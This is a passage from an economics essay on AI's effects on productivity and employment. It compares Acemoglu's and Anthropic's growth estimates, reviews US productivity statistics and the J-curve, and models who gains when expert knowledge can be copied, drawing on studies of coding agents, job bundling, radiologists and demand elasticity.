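| Acemoglu, original inputs | 0.1 points |
| The same, with all exposed tasks | 0.5 points |
| The same, with all exposed tasks and a 90% saving of labour time | 1.6 points |
| Anthropic, before adjustments | 1.8 points |
| Anthropic, allowing for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Anthropic, allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.6 to 0.8 points |

The third row is only a rough calculation, since the cost-share rule works best for small savings. It still suggests that Acemoglu and Anthropic reach different estimates mostly because they use different figures for how many of the exposed tasks firms will hand to AI and how much time AI saves on each, rather than because they rely on different economic theory.

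Anthropic then adjusted its own estimate of 1.8 points to account for tasks on which Claude fails. In chat conversations, Claude succeeded on about 70 per cent of the simplest tasks and 66 per cent of those at college level. Multiplying the time saved on each task by its success rate reduced the estimate to 1.2 points for chat conversations and 1.0 for work that businesses sent through their own software. These figures may still be too high, because the method counts a failed attempt as saving no time, but somebody who has to find the mistake and start again may lose time.

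A further correction accounts for tasks that depend on each other. A teacher who prepares lessons faster with AI still spends the same number of hours in the classroom. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The 1.8-point estimate assumes an elasticity of one. At 0.5, slow tasks limit the gains from faster ones, and the estimate drops to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for failures. At 1.5, workers can concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most, and the estimate before allowing for failures rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. Anthropic does not measure which value is right for real occupations, but the teacher's case suggests that values below one are common, at least as long as an occupation keeps some tasks that AI cannot speed up.

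These numbers may be too high, because Anthropic sells the product, Claude estimates its own usefulness, and people tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well. They may also be too low, because the sample predates Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that in software tests by the evaluation group METR, that model could handle tasks of about 5 hours, compared with 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5. An estimate that assumes AI will stay at its November 2025 level for ten years is bound to miss most of what AI does in that decade. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent now looks too low as a forecast, and about one percentage point a year is plausible if firms adopt AI widely.

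### What the official figures show

An extra percentage point a year would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Anthropic. That has not happened yet. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to the average of 2.2 per cent a year over the business cycle that began at the end of 2019.

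US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a full year, so the actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9 per cent. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1 per cent, which means the previous three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 per cent.

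Something similar happened a year earlier. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked productivity growth of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. Growth in the next quarter was 1.8 per cent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a trade-press copy of the official release. Firms had not abandoned AI in the meantime, so a single good quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect. Annual growth is steadier and does not show an acceleration either. CME Group lists 2.0 per cent for 2023, 3.0 per cent for 2024 and 2.2 per cent for 2025, and Used Car News has 2.1 per cent for 2025.

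The statistics are also too imprecise to rule out a small effect. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth over the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. That revision is larger than Acemoglu's whole annual effect, so the figures could never confirm or refute his original estimate. They could be used to test for an effect of one percentage point, but only over several years and after most firms had started to use AI seriously.

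Output per hour in the US has grown faster in the current business cycle than the 1.5 per cent a year it averaged between 2007 and 2019. AI may not be the reason, since the cycle began three years before ChatGPT and the pandemic also changed how people work and which businesses survived. Differences between industries in the latest quarter fit an AI effect somewhat better. Output per hour grew by only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, so the gains must have come from elsewhere, including services with a lot of office work. But this is only one quarter, and the official release did not explain the differences.

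AI's effect on productivity growth is hard to measure by comparing countries. Use of Claude closely follows income per head, so the countries that use it most also differ from the others in education, industry and investment. Any of these differences could help explain a gap in productivity growth between the United States and a poorer country. Comparisons would be more useful between similar economies that had taken up AI at very different speeds.

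Output per hour also cannot show whether new tasks are replacing those lost to automation, because it rises in either case. Pay is more informative, because hourly pay would keep falling behind output per hour if machines took over tasks and no new ones replaced them. Unit labour costs, the pay per unit of output, rose at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell at a rate of 0.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The fall is consistent with displacement, but swings of this size hide any trend that AI could have caused in a year.

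### The productivity J-curve

Gains from AI could already be on their way without appearing in the statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument about new technologies in general in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To get much from a major technology, a firm has to redesign its processes, train people and reorganise its data, and national accounts mostly leave out the value of what this work creates. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, so a graph of the error is shaped like a J.

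Imagine a firm of 100 people who each produce one unit of output a year. Five of them stop their usual work and spend a year redesigning the business around AI agents. The firm now produces 95 units with 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the five have been building something valuable. The next year they return to their usual jobs and the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent. This overstates the improvement, because the new output depends partly on the earlier investment, which statisticians did not count as an input.

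The history of computers fits this pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth then rose sharply in the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that US productivity in 2017 would be 15.9 per cent above its official level if the statistics counted the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. They infer the size of that investment from share prices, assuming that investors pay for a firm's know-how as well as its machines. The method is less reliable when investors are unusually hopeful about a technology, as they may be about AI.

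One objection to the J-curve is that it can excuse any absence of gains, because people can treat rising productivity as evidence that AI works and still explain flat productivity by saying that firms are investing. Computers are also a favourable example, because economists look for J-curves behind technologies that succeeded, and a technology that never raised productivity would have looked the same in its early years.

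Estimating how much investment would have to be hidden makes the theory easier to test. Unmeasured work worth 1 per cent of output lowers measured output by 1 per cent once, so to hide a percentage point of growth every year, it has to increase by another 1 per cent of output each year. After four years, US firms would be putting about $1.2 trillion a year into retraining and reorganisation that the accounts miss, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. This total excludes data centres because official statistics already count buildings and equipment as investment. Spending on that scale would be visible in company budgets and in how employees spend their time, and firms that adopted AI most heavily should show the deepest initial dip.

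A J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a point of productivity growth for some years, enough to conceal a modest effect of AI but not the growth in Amodei's scenario. US productivity is growing at its usual pace for this cycle, so there is little for a J-curve to explain so far. The output record up to the third quarter of 2026 therefore shows continuation. If AI can add a percentage point a year and firms are still investing to obtain it, measured growth should rise above 3 per cent and stay there once that investment levels off.

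## Who gains when expert knowledge can be copied

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, workers are interchangeable, so the model can show whether AI raises total pay but not whose pay rises. Economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model of the firm suits that question better because the people in it differ in how much they know. Expert knowledge is scarce because experts have limited hours, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI as it can pay for.

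### How a firm rations an expert's time

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a version of Garicano's model in which every project contains one problem. The problem's difficulty is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and nobody knows it in advance. A person with knowledge $z$ can solve any problem up to difficulty $z$, so $z$ is also the share of problems that person can solve. A solved problem produces one unit of output and an unsolved one produces nothing.

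A worker who gets stuck can ask an expert. Each question takes up a fraction $h$ of the time that a whole project takes, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer. Workers with knowledge $z$ get stuck on a share $1-z$ of their projects, so each of them uses $h(1-z)$ of the expert's time. The number of workers one expert can serve is therefore:

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

Suppose the associates in a law firm can solve half of the problems they meet ($z = 0.5$), and answering a question takes a fifth as long as a project ($h = 0.2$). Each associate then uses a tenth of a partner's time, so one partner can serve ten associates. The associates take on ten projects, solve five and ask about the other five. A partner with knowledge of 0.9 can solve four of those, so the team completes nine projects. If all eleven lawyers worked alone, they would complete 5.9 projects, five by the associates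 and 0.9 by the partner.

The team does better because the partner spends no time on problems that an associate can solve. This arrangement only makes sense if knowledge is tacit. If the firm could recognise hard problems in advance, it would send them straight to the partner instead of waiting for an associate to get stuck.

The model also explains why pay rises steeply near the top. If the partner's knowledge increased from 0.90 to 0.91, the team would complete an extra 0.1 projects, ten times the gain from the same improvement in someone working alone. Extra knowledge is worth less in an associate, because the partner would have solved most of the additional problems anyway. The associate's extra knowledge mainly saves some of the partner's time.

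### AI as a worker and as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs add a technology that turns computing power into any number of problem solvers, all with the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$. They compare two kinds of AI. Autonomous AI can take on projects as an associate does, or answer questions as a partner does. Non-autonomous AI can only answer questions, so a person still has to take on every project. AI agents are close to the autonomous kind, while software that suggests replies to a customer-service worker is non-autonomous.

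Who gains depends largely on what it costs to run the AI. In the model, computing power is so plentiful that some is left over after everybody has all the AI help they can use. If the AI is autonomous, it can use the leftover power to complete projects alone, producing $z_{AI}$ per unit of computing power on average. Nobody would rent out computing power for less than that, and competition stops the price from going higher. If the AI is non-autonomous, the leftover power has no use, so the price falls to zero.

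Suppose each of the law firm's ten associates earns 0.6 before AI arrives. The team produces 9, so 3 is left for the partner. An autonomous AI with the same knowledge as the associates, 0.5, becomes available at a price of 0.5. The partner can replace the associates with ten AI agents, pay 5 for them and keep 4. Associates have to accept 0.5 to compete. The partner's pay rises because the AI can do the associates' work but cannot answer the questions the associates ask.

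People who know less than the AI also lose the help of the most knowledgeable experts, who find it worthwhile to supervise agents instead. These workers must get help from people who know less than those experts, so they complete fewer projects.

Non-autonomous AI has almost the opposite effect. A beginner with no knowledge can take on a project, ask the AI and succeed with probability $z_{AI}$. The advice is free, so the beginner keeps everything the project earns. Experts gain less or lose, because the AI competes with them as an adviser and cannot take over routine projects for them.

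The table shows the model's solution for the values Ide and Talamàs use in their charts. Knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and a question takes half as long as a project ($h = 0.5$). Pay of 1 equals the output of one completed project.

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
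| Autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.85 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Non-autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.425 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Non-autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Ide and Talamàs conclude that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people and non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. This summary is right about the two ends of the scale but leaves out the middle. With autonomous AI at a knowledge level of 0.85, roughly the bottom 63 per cent of people and the top 5 per cent earn more than they did without AI, and everybody in between earns less. These people's knowledge used to be fairly scarce and is now close to what the AI knows.

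Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, because firms can use autonomous AI for everything an adviser can do and also put the leftover computing power to work on projects. However, the owners of computing power collect part of that output as rent, whereas people receive all of the output when AI can only advise. A government that restricted AI to advising would therefore give up some output for a more equal distribution of pay.

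### Moving between roles

AI also changes which people do routine work and which people answer questions. Without AI, about 76 per cent of people in the table's example are workers and 24 per cent are experts. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was an expert.

Basic autonomous AI moves some workers into expert roles. It makes routine work cheap and plentiful, so firms need more people to answer the questions that work produces. With AI's knowledge at 0.425, the share of experts rises to about 47 per cent, another 11 per cent of people work alone, and only 42 per cent remain workers. But people with knowledge between about 0.53 and 0.61 earn less as experts than they did as workers.

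Advanced autonomous AI turns some experts into workers. Answers cost less, so it is worth having more people take on projects, and the least knowledgeable experts cannot compete with the AI's advice. When the AI's knowledge level is 0.85, about 85 per cent of people are workers and 15 per cent are experts. The same AI could be basic in one country and advanced in another, because becoming an expert takes more knowledge where the population is better educated or communication is easier.

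Ide and Talamàs cite some signs of the upward movement. In a 2022 survey of lawyers who handle mergers, junior lawyers spent more time with clients and on legal analysis after software took over document review. Researchers studying investment banking found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors had been involved in, which fits the prediction that the best experts will turn to supervising machines. These reports cover only two professions, and neither measures changes in pay.

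### When AI knows nearly as much as the experts

The gain to experts depends on their staying ahead of the AI. An expert with knowledge $s$ who supervises autonomous AI can answer $1/h$ questions in the time a project takes. The AI has already solved everything up to $z_{AI}$, so the expert can solve only a share $(s-z_{AI})/(1-z_{AI})$ of the problems that remain. Each success rescues a project that would otherwise have failed, and the expert's pay is:

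$$w(s) = \frac{1}{h} \times \frac{s - z_{AI}}{1 - z_{AI}}$$

For the law partner with knowledge of 0.9, this is 4 if the AI's knowledge is 0.5, as before. If the AI improves to 0.8, the figure falls to 2.5, because the partner can answer only half of the questions. At 0.88 it is about 0.83, and the partner would earn more by working alone, because most of the problems the AI fails on are too hard for the partner as well.

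Only a person who can solve every problem avoids this decline, so the top of the pay scale stays at 2.00 in both autonomous rows of the table. The winners near the top shrink from about 39 per cent of people when AI's knowledge is 0.425 to about 5 per cent when it is 0.85. If AI's knowledge reaches exactly 1, no questions are left to answer, and the most knowledgeable person becomes a perfect substitute for the AI and earns 1, compared with 1.58 before AI existed. The claim that autonomous AI benefits top experts therefore holds only while AI knows less than they do.

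The result also depends on plentiful computing power. If computing power were scarce, its owners could charge more for it and take some of the experts' gain. The model also assumes that there are always more projects worth doing than people and machines to do them, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs find that if computing power outstrips the supply of projects, everybody who knows less than the AI loses their job, while the most knowledgeable people still work on the problems it cannot solve. Amodei's warning about unemployment is much closer to this version. The main model is not evidence against his warning, because it assumes full employment.

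Treating knowledge as a single scale is another simplification. Current AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, so neither can solve every problem the other can. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) study AI that is ahead of people in one kind of knowledge and behind in another. Suppose an AI hands a person 100 problems it cannot solve, and the person can solve 40 of them. If the AI learns to solve 30 of the other 60, the person solves 40 out of the remaining 70, and an hour of their time is worth more. If the AI instead learns to solve 30 of the person's 40, the person solves only 10 out of 70. AI that improves at what people are good at can therefore raise their pay, as long as it mostly takes over problems they would have failed to solve.

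In the basic model, AI also makes no mistakes that go unnoticed. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add mistakes that look correct to anyone who does not know the subject. If AI carries out the workers' tasks, firms in their model hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, because somebody has to check the output. If AI only helps the workers, firms can hire people who know less. Workers also need less knowledge when AI does the experts' part of the work, because help becomes cheaper. The number of workers per expert falls at first and rises only when AI gets much better, so demand for experts could hold up for some time.

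### Evidence on novices and experts

In the best-known study of an AI adviser, which covers the early period of chatbots, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-service workers at a large software firm that introduced one. Novices and low-skilled workers became 34 per cent more productive, while the productivity of the most experienced hardly changed, according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average gain at 14 to 15 per cent. A person still handled every conversation, so the larger gains for novices and low-skilled workers are what Ide and Talamàs predict for non-autonomous AI.

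Early coding assistants, which suggested how to complete a line or block of code as the programmer typed, produced similar results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments, with 4,867 programmers in total, in which companies gave the tool to a random selection of them. Those with the tool completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced programmers used it more and gained more. The margin of error is wide, so the true average increase could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

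Studies of coding agents have found advantages for skilled users. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that used Cursor's agent, and *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results. Companies added 39 per cent more pieces of finished code to their projects each week after the agent became the default, without having to undo more of them later. Programmers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often, whereas less experienced programmers had accepted more from the older completion tools. LeadDev reports that experienced programmers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation before asking it to write code.

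Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user knew about the task, rather than their job title or general programming skill. A single instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time. The rate for intermediate users and above was between 28 and 33 per cent, after Anthropic allowed for differences in the type and value of the work. Most of the advantage therefore came from knowing a subject reasonably well, and deep expertise added little.

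These results show that skill matters when people use agents, but not that skilled people gain more from them. Experts would probably have succeeded more often than novices even without AI, and Anthropic had no comparison group working without it to measure that difference. Claude also judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Sarkar's study measured how much of an agent's code people accepted, which is not the same as how much they got done.

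Research that measures gains has reached different conclusions. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise AI-written code in the public work of 160,097 programmers. They estimate that AI had raised output by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent, but only the experienced ones became more productive, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. This fits the idea that AI favours experts, but it is harder to reconcile with the explanation based on autonomy, because agents were still uncommon in 2024.

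Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study more than 100,000 programmers up to 2026 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, including the use of agents that work unsupervised until a task is complete. They find larger gains for less active programmers. This seems to contradict Ide and Talamàs, although a programmer can be inactive on public projects and still be an expert. Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which agents made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, so expertise did not guarantee a gain from early agents.

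In the experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), novices with coding agents submitted code as accurate as that of experts with agents, but understood it less well. When participants had to extend the code afterwards, those who had used an agent did little better than those who had not. The answer to who gains may therefore depend on whether a study measures the finished task or what the person can do next.

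The prediction about non-autonomous AI has good support, but the one about autonomous AI is still unproven. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure people's knowledge and then give agents to a random selection of them. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a plan for such a test in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They plan to measure six components of expertise, including coding knowledge and career experience, and to have the same models attempt every task without a person.

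### Which part of the job AI takes over

Garicano's model divides work between people by difficulty, but most jobs contain both hard and easy tasks. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on whether it removes the hard tasks or the easy ones. They assume that each person in an occupation has to do every task that has not been automated, so somebody who lacks the expertise for one of those tasks cannot hold the job.

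If a machine takes over the hardest tasks in an occupation, more people qualify for it, so employment grows and pay falls relative to other occupations. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the hard ones remain and fewer people qualify, so employment falls and pay rises.

Computers affected two kinds of clerk differently. They took over much of the basic bookkeeping that accounting clerks did, leaving the clerks with problems that required training. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, such as checking stock records for problems, and kept the counting and weighing. Over the same period, their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30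 to $12.43. Both jobs involved a lot of routine work, so exposure to computers alone would not have predicted these opposite changes.

Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation made taxi drivers' detailed knowledge of local streets much less valuable. Autor and Thompson show that employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 per cent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 per cent above it in 2018. Their hourly pay rose by 16 per cent between 1980 and 2018, compared with 20 per cent in other occupations. Ride-hailing apps also made the job easier to enter, so navigation does not explain all of the growth in employment.

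Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. As they predicted, occupations whose remaining and new tasks required more expertise had faster pay growth and slower employment growth. But changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations of the same broad type, and about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may also fall simply because each clerk gets more done and employers need fewer of them.

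In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI adviser raises the pay of people who know little. Satellite navigation is such an adviser, yet taxi drivers' relative pay fell. These results seem to conflict, but they are compatible because the model concerns individuals, while the taxi result concerns an occupation. Someone who earned less in another job can gain by becoming a driver, while an experienced driver loses the extra pay that came from knowing the streets. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes how an occupation's pay depends on which of two effects is larger. AI raises pay by making each person more productive and lowers it by letting more people in.

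Writing code was an expert part of a professional programmer's job. In Anthropic's data, sessions that produced code reached verified success 34 per cent of the time for people in software occupations and 29 per cent of the time for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows which rules a program must enforce can now get a working version without knowing the programming language. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, this should hold down the pay of people whose main expertise is writing code, while the accountant's knowledge of the rules becomes more useful.

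The third regularity, that expertise is scarce because the people who have it have limited time, has therefore begun to break for knowledge that agents already have, such as how to write ordinary code. It still holds for knowledge that agents lack, and experts with such knowledge can now apply it to many more projects. How long they keep that advantage depends on how quickly agents learn what they know.

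## Why automating most of a job need not remove the job

An employer who hires an accountant pays for a whole job made up of many tasks. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu build their book *Messy Jobs* (2026) on this observation, arguing that a worker's prospects depend less on whether AI can do a task than on what it costs to separate that task from the rest of the job.

### Weak and strong bundles

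In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) consider a job with two tasks. AI can help a person who still does both, or it can take over one and leave the person with the other. The bundle is weak if separating the tasks costs little. AI then takes over one task, the job narrows, and demand for workers falls if customers buy little more at the lower price. If separation costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and the person still sells the whole service with AI's help and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

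In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains that splitting a job between AI and people can be inefficient, partly because firms often cannot tell in advance which task a customer will need. A call about a small bug may turn out to concern a serious problem with the account, and every handover between AI and a person takes time. A customer-service firm in Hangzhou had used its own specialised model for two years and still needed people to notice what callers did not say outright. A senior manager there said that splitting off the routine work would mean switching between AI and people too often.

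Tasks also stay together when doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. Responsibility also keeps tasks together. If AI drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, the bank that relies on the audit can sue the accountant. Managers are also responsible for decisions that no contract covers, such as whether the electrician or the plumber goes first when both need the same wall on the same day. Garicano accepts that an AI could in principle have such authority, but no courts or licensing bodies yet exist to hold it to account.

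A job's tasks can be separated when requests are predictable and each task makes sense on its own, as with booking a flight. Employment of US travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation removed the weak part of the job and left agents with the strong part. A reader of Silicon Continent objected that the average may have risen only because the worst-paid agents left.

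In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that accountants and auditors had a 94 per cent probability of being automated. The US now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show their number growing by 5 per cent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6 per cent. Garicano argues that this is because accountants interpret the law for a particular client and carry the legal risk, whereas recording transactions is easy to separate from other work.

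This reasoning can become circular, because any job that survived can be called a strong bundle. To avoid that, researchers would have to measure the cost of separating a job's tasks before they know what happened to the job, and they have hardly begun. Garicano said that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). He still expects jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks to be only a few per cent of the total. His examples of such tasks, as Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy*, include writing a well-specified function and drafting a routine contract clause, which are a large part of what junior programmers and lawyers do.

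### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

AI has spread through radiology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). These products flag urgent scans, measure organs and help to draft reports. Yet the College calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and patients at some hospitals wait more than a month. According to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists has grown by 17 per cent since 2016, and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. That is a rise of roughly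 63 per cent before inflation, so demand must have grown much faster than supply.

Hinton's advice was therefore bad, but bundling is only one possible reason. An ageing population needs more scans, which would have raised demand for radiologists even if AI had taken over much of their work. Nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would employ today without AI.

Studies of how doctors use the software support the bundling explanation more directly. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes CheXpert, a program designed to read scans as a radiologist would. It could not use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on to interpret an image. Doctors also had no way to tell when to trust it. They often overruled the program when it was confident, and dropped their own better judgement when it was uncertain. Frontier models can read a patient's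 notes as well as the scan, so part of this gap is closing, but they still do not consult the surgeon in person or take responsibility for a missed tumour.

William Blair's *The Biggest Misconception in the AI Jobs Debate* reports another argument from Garicano, this one about demand. If AI makes reading a scan almost free, doctors may order more scans, and each scan adds work that AI does not do. This is the Jevons paradox again, and its effect on employment depends on how much more people buy when the price falls.

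### When the last 10 per cent expands

Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by about 0.5 per cent. Suppose AI cuts the human labour in each unit of output to a fraction $a$ of what it was, and the price falls to the same fraction. Sales are then $a^{-\varepsilon}$ times their old level. Each unit needs only $a$ times as much labour, so employment relative to its old level is:

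$$a \times a^{-\varepsilon} = a^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, $a$ is 0.1.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales, relative to before | Employment, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 316% |

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the top row with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm dismisses nine workers. Amodei's remark that everybody would do the remaining 10 per cent of the job holds only if the elasticity is at least 1.

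The formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving, but they may not, because AI costs money to run, firms have other costs such as rent, and a firm with few competitors can keep the difference as profit. If the labour per unit falls by 90 per cent but the price only halves, an elasticity of 1.5 leaves employment at 28 per cent of its old level rather than 316 per cent. Keeping employment at its old level would take an elasticity of about 3.3. The formula also assumes that quality stays the same, that customers do not start doing the work themselves, and that the elasticity is constant however far the price falls.

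The elasticity of demand is unlikely to stay constant over a tenfold fall in price. In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, James Bessen argues that demand is elastic while a product is expensive and many people go without it, but becomes inelastic once most people have enough. As prices fall, employment in the industry therefore rises at first and later declines. Bessen (2018) found this pattern in US textiles, steel and cars, where elasticities were between 2.13 and 6.77 early on and between 0.02 and 0.16 more than a century later.

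The same can happen within one wave of automation. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1.5 until the price has halved and 0.5 after that. Employment is up 41 per cent when the price has halved, but 37 per cent below its starting level by the time the price has fallen to a tenth. AI could bring about in a few years a change that took a century in textiles, so employment growth in an occupation now would not be good evidence about its later size.

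Workers might also keep their jobs without selling more, by doing the remaining part better. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on strategy. Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this the focus effect. Their model multiplies together the quality of every task in a job, so one bad task spoils the result, and it makes quality proportional to the hours a person spends. If AI takes over nine of ten tasks, the worker can spend ten times as long on the last one. With $\theta$ as the quality of AI's work relative to the person's earlier work, total output rises if:

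$$\theta^{9} \times 10 > 1$$

Output increases whenever $\theta$ is above about 0.77, so it can increase even if AI does each of its nine tasks noticeably worse than the person did. The result depends heavily on the assumption about hours. Spending ten times as long on legal strategy might make the strategy somewhat better, but hardly ten times as good.

### Evidence on demand

Software has the best record of elastic demand. Researchers at Boston University's TPRI (2026) argue that greater productivity in software led to lower prices, better quality and many new products, and that employment of developers grew as a result. But much useful software did not yet exist during that period. In their study of programmers, Demirer and colleagues also looked at more recent data from four large app marketplaces, and found somewhat more new apps but no increase in app use. People have limited time to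 spend on their phones, so consumer apps may be closer to saturation than the software that businesses commission for themselves.

For other services, the closest substitute for an elasticity is what clients ask freelancers to do. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. The team works at OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers go together. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the share of postings changed as follows:

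| Kind of work | Change in share of Upwork postings |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 points |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 points |
| International and immigration law | +0.41 points |
| Customer service and technical support | +0.11 points |
| Content writing | −0.57 points |
| Web development | −1.98 points |

The increase in legal work's share of postings is consistent with elastic demand, since a small business that could not afford a lawyer before may now hire one for a few hours to finish an AI draft. But the share can rise even if the number of legal postings falls, and the figures do not include price changes. The shares for web and mobile development moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, so software work as a whole did not lose much of its share.

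Writing was hit harder. Content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as all postings over the two years to the first half of 2025. Content and business writing together make up about a quarter of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample, compared with under 2 per cent of the postings. Here the client seems to have taken over the last 10 per cent of the job. Even if demand for text is very elastic, that doesn't help a copywriter whose customers now write their own product descriptions. Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 kinds of work fitted this sort of substitution, gaining share where ChatGPT use was relatively low or losing it where use was high.

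Demand for customer support is probably inelastic, because people call when something goes wrong, and cheaper support does not make that happen more often. But companies might add a telephone line where they had offered only an email address. Demand for translation could be elastic or inelastic. Much text goes untranslated because of the cost, but a court does not need more certified documents when each becomes cheaper. *The one piece of data that could actually shed light* reports that Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect elasticities across the economy. Without them, a forecast that AI will increase employment in one of these occupations is mostly a guess about demand.

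### Ten people instead of thirty-five

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, has described a case in which the bundle is weak. In October 2026 he told Axios that, given a choice between 20 of the council's staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI (Irwin, *AI economic research is getting really good*, 2026).

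After many former colleagues objected, Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, arguing that around ten people with AI could now do most of what about 35 people at the Council did in his time. Those ten would meet officials, talk to Congress and the press, and test ideas on outside economists, while AI did most of the analysis and writing.

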